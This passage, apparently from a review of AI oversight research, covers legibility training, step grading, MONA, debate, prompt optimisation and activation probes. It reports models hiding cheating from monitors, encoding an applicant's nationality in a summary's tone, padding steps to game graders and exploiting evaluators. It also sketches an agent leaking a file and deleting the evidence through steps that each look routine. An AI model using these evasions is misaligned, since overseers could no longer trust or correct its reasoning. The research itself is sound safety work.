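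The researchers also tried to repair a programming model that had learned to fool its monitor. At the start, the model cheated on about 95% of tasks, and the monitor's verdicts were right only 7% of the time. After the extra training, the model cheated on about 12% of tasks, and the monitor was right about 79% of the time. It's encouraging that the damage was reversible, but the drop in cheating is a little puzzling because the new reward didn't address cheating. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to cheat mainly after misleading reasoning, so making its reasoning informative again also reduced the cheating.

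This side effect makes the method harder to use for finding out how an existing model behaves, which requires making the model's reasoning clearer without changing its behaviour. Applying the method to Qwen3-32B made the model safer, reducing its compliance with harmful requests from 34% to between 5% and 12%.

A more basic limitation is that the reward depends only on how the text affects the model being trained, not on whether anyone else can read it. If that model can interpret "h50 sqf" and the text makes its answer more predictable, sample B gets the same reward as an equally informative passage of prose. A mutual-information reward can therefore reinforce a private code just as an outcome-only reward can, and perhaps more strongly, because it rewards text that the model relies on.

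Anwar and colleagues saw signs of this in a deliberately adversarial test. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for solving simple equations while making a monitor think it would fail. Without the mutual-information reward, the model left steps out and solved about 60% of the problems. With it, five runs went three different ways:

- In one, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and wrote clear, complete reasoning.
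- In three, it partly fooled the monitor, sometimes by writing mistakes that it then ignored when answering.
- In one, it wrote heavily encoded text that the monitor rejected. This run had by far the highest mutual information, but the model failed at the equations.

The last run used a different monitor prompt, which made leaving steps out less effective. It shows that the reward can push a model towards a private language when another reward favours fooling the reader. It doesn't show a working private language, since the model could no longer do the task.

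Anwar and colleagues also told GPT-OSS-120B that its evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of reasoning chains containing at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55%, and the mutual-information score rose by about a quarter. The researchers consider the gaming limited, because the model explicitly discussed exploiting the evaluator in only about 1% of chains and still wrote nearly complete reasoning. Copying the answer also adds little to the score when the other chains lead to the same answer. Still, the increase in copying was large given that the model had only been told what the evaluator rewarded.

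### Comparing the readers

These methods all add something to outcome-only reward, but only the first three add another reader:

| Method | Reader | What earns the reward | Cost found so far | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game | Small model, retrained each round | A right answer that the reader finds convincing | About 20 points of accuracy | Find errors or filler that the reader accepts |
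| Solver and translator | Small model, retrained each round | Keeping the solver's answer and convincing the reader | Almost no accuracy, but a second model to run | Invent a tidy argument the solver never used |
| RLTR | Smaller model, fixed | Reasoning that the reader can finish correctly | 7% more computation per step, and 5 points of accuracy on Llama | State the answer early |
| Mutual information | The model itself | Reasoning that makes its own output more predictable | Longer reasoning, and lower accuracy in some runs | Use a private code, or copy the answer |

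The losses in accuracy aren't directly comparable, since the models and tasks differ. But the losses were small for two of the methods, which suggests that models can be trained to write legible solutions without losing much accuracy, at least on mathematics problems with short answers.

RLTR uses a fixed receiver that never learns from the model it reads, so the model can't train it to understand a shorthand. A prover and verifier could in principle develop one over the rounds, because each verifier learns from earlier provers' solutions. The human trial is reassuring, since people who had never seen the solutions before could check them. Using several fixed readers from different developers should reduce the remaining risk that a model writes solutions only its own family can follow, much as other-play keeps a Hanabi agent from relying on one partner's conventions.

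Anwar and colleagues suggest a similar change to their own method, calculating the mutual information from the monitor's probabilities instead of the model's. A private code would then earn little reward, because the monitor couldn't use it to predict the output. They expect this to be harder to estimate and train, and they have not tried it.

Most of these methods also require known correct answers during training. Researchers train the verifier on solutions they have already marked as correct or incorrect, and RLTR requires a way to check whether the receiver succeeded. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained to explain clearly on problems with known answers would also do so on problems without them, but they trained on only one easy dataset and could not test this. Mutual information can be measured without known answers, which makes it attractive for open-ended work, but it doesn't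 distinguish good reasoning from bad reasoning that leads predictably to a bad output.

It is also unclear how long a small model will remain a good substitute for a person. OpenAI's human trial used school mathematics, which people can check without help, so it could not show what happens when the work is too hard for them to check alone. A trial on research mathematics or large programs, with expert checkers who have hours instead of seconds, would be much more informative.

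## Trials of supervising steps, approving plans and reading internals

Checkability training rewards whole solutions that a second reader can use or verify. Some other remedies try to prevent opaque solutions by rewarding only the steps or plans that an overseer endorses. Others try to expose what a model has learned, or to help people judge results they can't follow.

### Grading steps instead of answers

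In process supervision, a person or a model grades each step of a solution, so bad steps lower the reward even when the answer is right. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared this with outcome supervision on school mathematics in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model in several ways and sampled 96 solutions to each problem. They chose one solution per problem, either by taking the most common answer or by using a grading model, and asked people to check the working behind the right answers.

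| How the model learned | How the researchers chose a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with flawed working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Reward for right answers | Grader trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions, then reward for right answers | Grader trained on answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions, then reward for right steps | Grader trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

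The model in the third row did just as well without step grades, although the paper's summary makes them look essential by contrasting 12.4% with 3.8%. That model had first imitated human solutions, which the researchers count as a kind of process supervision, and Yu and colleagues' worked examples later had a similar effect. The percentages are also rough. Counting only mistakes that both human raters found would lower the 12.4% to 2.1%, and counting every mistake that either of them found would raise it to 22.8%.

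*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more labels. People labeled about 800,000 steps in solutions by a model based on GPT-4, and the researchers trained a grader to predict those labels. The grader scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is right, so a ten-step solution whose steps each have a 95% chance of being right scores about 0.60.

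The grader picked a correct solution from many samples for 78.2% of competition problems. On exams published after the model's training data, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers. The researchers never used the grader to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the study is good evidence that step labels produce a better grader, but not that training a model to satisfy the grader makes its solutions easier to follow. Lightman and colleagues expected that it would, because the training would encourage reasoning that people endorse. Baker, one of those colleagues, later led an OpenAI experiment in which an agent learned to hide its cheating when its chain of thought was penalized.

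### Padding the number of steps

More recent studies have used step grades as a reward, and models have often responded by changing how they divide up their work. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with several rewards based on a grader's verdicts. One of them was

reward = 0.4 × (share of steps marked correct) + 0.6 × (1 if the grader accepts the answer)

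Suppose a solution has four steps and only the last is wrong. It receives 0.4 times the fraction of correct steps, or 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30. If the model splits each of the three correct steps into three smaller ones, nine of the ten steps are correct and the solution receives 0.4 × 9/10 = 0.36, although it is no closer to the answer. In the experiment, the solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39 during training, as the model broke simple additions into several calculations.

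Another reward divided the credit for each step by the number of steps, and the model learned to put its whole solution in a single step. Both habits make solutions harder to follow, because a reader has to either find the main idea among thirty-nine trivial steps or check one enormous step with no place to stop.

Rahman and colleagues got better results when the grader explained its judgement of every step but only its final verdict counted towards the reward. A model trained this way averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for ordinary RLVR. A grader that judged the steps without explanations gave almost no improvement (44.1%). Checking the steps carefully can therefore make training more effective, but the researchers measured accuracy, not whether people found the solutions easier to follow.

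*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the grader only to find the first mistake in a failed solution. Sample C from the odd-numbers example, for example, pairs the numbers correctly but then counts 24 pairs instead of 25. Outcome-only training penalises the correct pairing as much as the miscount. The paper's method instead rewards the correct steps before the mistake, at half the rate of a fully correct solution.

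Rewarding everything before the mistake led to step inflation again. Withholding reward from the last part of the correct opening mostly prevented this, and average accuracy was 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than with GRPO. But the method does little for legibility because it uses the grader only when the final answer is wrong, so Sample B ("odds h50 sqf") would still earn full reward.

Step graders are also unreliable targets for training. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained models only to satisfy such graders, and rewards rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five public graders by changing solutions in ways that should not affect the grade. Two of the graders, including the Qwen2.5-Math-PRM that Liu and colleagues used, were most sensitive to step inflation.

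*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Gandhudi, 2026) studies flawed checkers using a task for which a perfect checker exists. The model decides whether to authorise a request under a set of rules and cites its reasons. The rules cover only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can list every minimal set of reasons that would justify each decision. Gandhudi weakened this checker in seven realistic ways, such as using outdated rules or a language model as the judge, and training against the flawed versions led to reward hacking. An audit of the flawed checker, together with a short trial run, predicted which kind of failure would follow. That warning would be useful to developers, but the audit compares the flawed checker with a perfect one, which most real tasks lack.

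### Correct steps in a plan nobody understands

Even a perfect step grader would not make a whole solution understandable. A step is correct if it follows from what came before, and a reader can confirm this without knowing why the model took it or where it leads. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the extreme case, since a program has checked every step and people still can't follow the argument. Lightman and colleagues saw a milder version early in their project, when people guided solutions one step at a time and often got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made hardly any progress.

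This may not matter much in mathematics, because a chain of correct steps guarantees a correct conclusion, but an agent's plan can be harmful even when each step looks acceptable. For example, an agent might copy a file to a shared folder, change who can open the folder, and delete an old log. An overseer might approve each action as routine, but together they could leak the file and remove the evidence. Process supervision can therefore prevent steps that a grader can't follow without ensuring that an overseer can follow the whole plan.

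### Approving plans in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method for such plans. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of an action includes the rewards that follow later, so training reinforces the first move of a successful plan even if nobody knows why the plan works. MONA replaces those later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

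ordinary value of an action = reward now + expected later rewards

MONA value of an action = reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how promising the action is, made without seeing what happens next. A plan the overseer can't follow therefore gets no extra reward for succeeding.

The simplest test is a small grid game called Camera Dropbox. The agent should push one box into a hole. Each box that goes in adds 1 point, and each move subtracts 0.01. A camera is pointed at the hole, and the game ends when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can score twice.

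Suppose the intended plan takes 5 moves and the cheat takes 15 (both numbers are invented). The overseer expects the agent to push in one box and finish. A first move towards the hole leaves 4 moves, so the overseer's estimate is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. A first move towards the camera takes the agent further away and leaves 6 moves, so the estimate is 0.94.

| First move | Reward now | Later rewards if the plan succeeds | Ordinary value | Overseer's approval | MONA value |
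|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the hole | −0.01 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Towards the camera | −0.01 | 1.86 | 1.85 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Ordinary training strongly favors the cheat, blocking the camera, while MONA slightly favors the intended plan. The overseer only needs to see no reason to block the camera, and doesn't need to know that doing so is a cheat.

The experiments came out the same way. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original study's released data for agents that used neural networks. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

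Those MONA agents had a perfect overseer, which calculated the value of each move under the intended plan. Heath tried a more realistic overseer, a model trained on examples to tell intended play from cheating. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study, so the agents may have needed more training.

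### A code hidden in the tone of a summary

Another test by Farquhar and colleagues shows how a model can develop a private code in readable English. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application after reading only the rewrite. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite.

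With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than anyone could without knowing the nationality, and the monitor penalised almost nothing. The model had learned to encode nationality in its tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, then based its decision on the tone. Because the model both wrote and read these descriptions, like an agent in self-play, it could rely on a signal that an outsider would take for ordinary caution.

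The monitor's penalty does not seem to have caused this. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid nationality in the tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

MONA removed the incentive to use the code, because the rewrite was no longer rewarded for the decision that followed. The model then scored about as well as it could without using nationality. But the code came back when the researchers based approval on how well a fixed copy of the model finished the task. Approval has to depend on whether the plan looks good to the overseer, not on whether it worked.

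### What MONA costs

MONA agents earn less of the reward they train on, almost by definition, which can be an advantage if the reward is flawed. In a third experiment, the model wrote its own tests and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs, as judged by separate tests.

When the reward is sound, MONA can miss good strategies that its overseers don't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues accept that it would probably never have found AlphaGo's 37th move, because the human experts who watched the move could not see its promise. A MONA agent can still surpass its overseer to some extent. The researchers prove that if the approval for each action equals the result an expert would expect to achieve after it, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because it always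 picks the best next action and the expert may not. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they consider the risks from strange strategies limited.

MONA can prevent opaque plans that take many actions, but it also does not prevent cheating or opacity within one step. For example, a model can cheat in one step by writing a program that stores the expected test results. A model's entire response to a mathematics question is also one step, because nothing outside the model reacts until the response is finished, so MONA does not prevent the response from being opaque. For ordinary RLVR on single questions, MONA would therefore amount to adding the overseer's opinion of the text to the reward.

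### Letting two models argue

MONA depends on an overseer who can judge whether an action is promising. Debate is meant to make judging easier. Two equally capable models argue about an answer, and a person or a weaker model decides which of them is right. The judge only has to recognise a mistake once a debater has pointed it out. In sample C, one debater would object that 50 numbers make 25 pairs, and the judge would only have to halve 50 to check. On harder problems, the judge still has to understand the point in dispute and avoid being persuaded by a more eloquent debater who is wrong.

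The evidence that judges can do this is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the accuracy of human judges rose from 41.3% before the debates to 57.61% afterwards (p = 0.028), but they were still wrong more than two times in five. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, but the rise there, from 50.56% to 58.43%, had a p-value of 1.0 and so is no evidence of a real effect. When weaker AI models were the judges, the effect of debate ranged from a significant improvement in accuracy to a decline.

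*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for AI judges. It finds that a weak model provides better reward labels for a stronger model's answers after a debate than after seeing the answer alone or hearing from a single adviser. The two papers gave their judges different tasks, so both could be right. The second paper also describes earlier work on four oversight games, in which debate did best for a given gap in ability. Debate is meant for overseeing stronger systems, but all four games, including debate, became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger.

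*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were more convincing when they argued for what they already believed. This is a hopeful sign, because it gives true answers an advantage if the models' beliefs are mostly true. But the questions were subjective and had no known right answers, so the researchers could not check whether the judges ended up closer to the truth.

Debate mostly works around opaque reasoning instead of making it clearer. A judge can reach a sound verdict on an answer without following the reasoning that produced it, if a debater can explain the decisive objection in terms the judge understands.

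### Storing what the model learns as text

The training methods described so far all change a model's parameters, which nobody can read directly. Prompt optimisation leaves the parameters unchanged and improves the written instructions the model receives with each task. One such method, GEPA, has a language model repeatedly revise the instructions to earn a higher reward. Any strategy GEPA discovers has to appear in the instructions, usually in plain English.

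In 2026, researchers compared this with reinforcement learning in three settings with deliberately flawed rewards:

| Task | What earned the reward |
|---|---|
| Answer multiple-choice questions, half of which contain a hint at a wrong answer | Following the hint if there was one, and answering correctly otherwise |
| Respond to users with false or speculative ideas | Agreeing with users who had trusted AI advice before, and correcting sceptical ones |
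| Link words through common phrases, then criticise the links | Insisting that the links were sound, because the grader read the criticism |

In all three settings, most of the prompts that caused frequent cheating described the cheating. Models that had learned to cheat at similar rates through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their chains of thought. In the second setting, one optimised prompt had the model check how the user had treated earlier advice and deny or confirm a conspiracy theory accordingly. The models trained by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned that they treated trusting users differently.

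A readable strategy is also easier to correct. When the researchers had a language model delete the instructions to cheat, cheating fell and performance on the real task generally improved. Each run produces only one prompt, so a person could make the deletions instead.

In two of the three settings, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. The gap narrowed when GEPA was given examples from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, even without that model's chain of thought. Used this way, prompt optimisation could help expose what an opaque model has learned, as well as prevent new models from becoming opaque.

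The comparison probably makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers chose settings in which a model could cheat without reasoning about it in writing. The prompt also shows only what the optimiser added, so it can leave out behaviour the model already had. In an early version of the word game, for example, the model already tended to skip the criticism, so the prompt didn't need to mention it. Sometimes harmless-looking wording still caused a little cheating after the obvious instructions had been removed. The method also requires a strategy that can be put into words, which is easy for flattering gullible users but hard for a strong chess player's sense of a position.

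### Reading a model's activations

If a model's text is missing or misleading, an overseer can try to read its activations. This would be most useful for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which can do much of its reasoning without writing it out. Reading activations exposes opaque reasoning but doesn't prevent it, because training still doesn't reward the model for being easy to read.

The simplest tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each of n activations by a weight and adds up the results:

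score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + ... + wₙaₙ + b

Researchers collect examples that they know contain something, such as a lie, and others that they know do not. They choose the weights and the constant b so that the score is high for the first group and low for the second. The probe can then flag lies in new activations, if its score tracks lying and not some other difference between the groups.

In a UK AISI report, Taylor and colleagues say that developers have begun to use simple tools like probes for some purposes in released products, but more advanced methods are still experimental. They add that a problem is usually much harder to catch when the model is unaware of it, as with an isolated backdoor.

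A more ambitious approach is to translate a model's activations into English. The translation can be fluent but wrong, and nobody has a correct one to compare it with. Researchers can give a model a secret and see whether the translation reveals it, but this tests only the kinds of secret they think of. Developers would also have to be careful about basing rewards on the translations, because a model might learn to hide things from this monitor too.

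The need for such tools could grow even if models keep writing readable text. Taylor and colleagues warn that future systems may store their memories as lists of numbers instead of notes, or keep updating their parameters between sessions. An overseer could then read everything the system wrote and still miss much of the information it had stored.

### Concepts that people lack

A deeper objection is that a capable model may think partly in concepts that people don't have. A probe needs labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of a concept they don't know. A translation into English would replace an unfamiliar concept with the nearest familiar one. It might produce "regroup" for AlphaZero's surprising queen move, for example. A chess player would understand the word and might feel that it explained the move, but still wouldn't know when to regroup and when to attack.

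How serious this is depends partly on where a model's concepts come from. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, whereas a language model first trains on human writing and probably gets most of its concepts from it. Long reinforcement learning could change those concepts or add new ones. Researchers could train probes on the same model before and after reinforcement learning to see whether familiar concepts become harder to find.

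People can also learn new concepts, as the grandmasters did with some of AlphaZero's ideas. But anyone can tell who wins a chess game, and people might have no comparable way to check their understanding of a new concept in a field such as computer security or persuasion. They could ask the model to teach them, but would then have to trust its explanation.

An overseer may not need to understand every concept a model uses. Questions such as whether a model is lying, or whether its decision depends on someone's nationality, involve ordinary human concepts, even if the model's method is strange. Farquhar and colleagues didn't have to decode their loan model's choice of words to confirm that it was using nationality. They changed the nationality on each application, left everything else the same, and saw the model's performance fall sharply. But they knew to change nationality. If a model's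 decisions depended on something people had no concept of, nobody would know what to vary.
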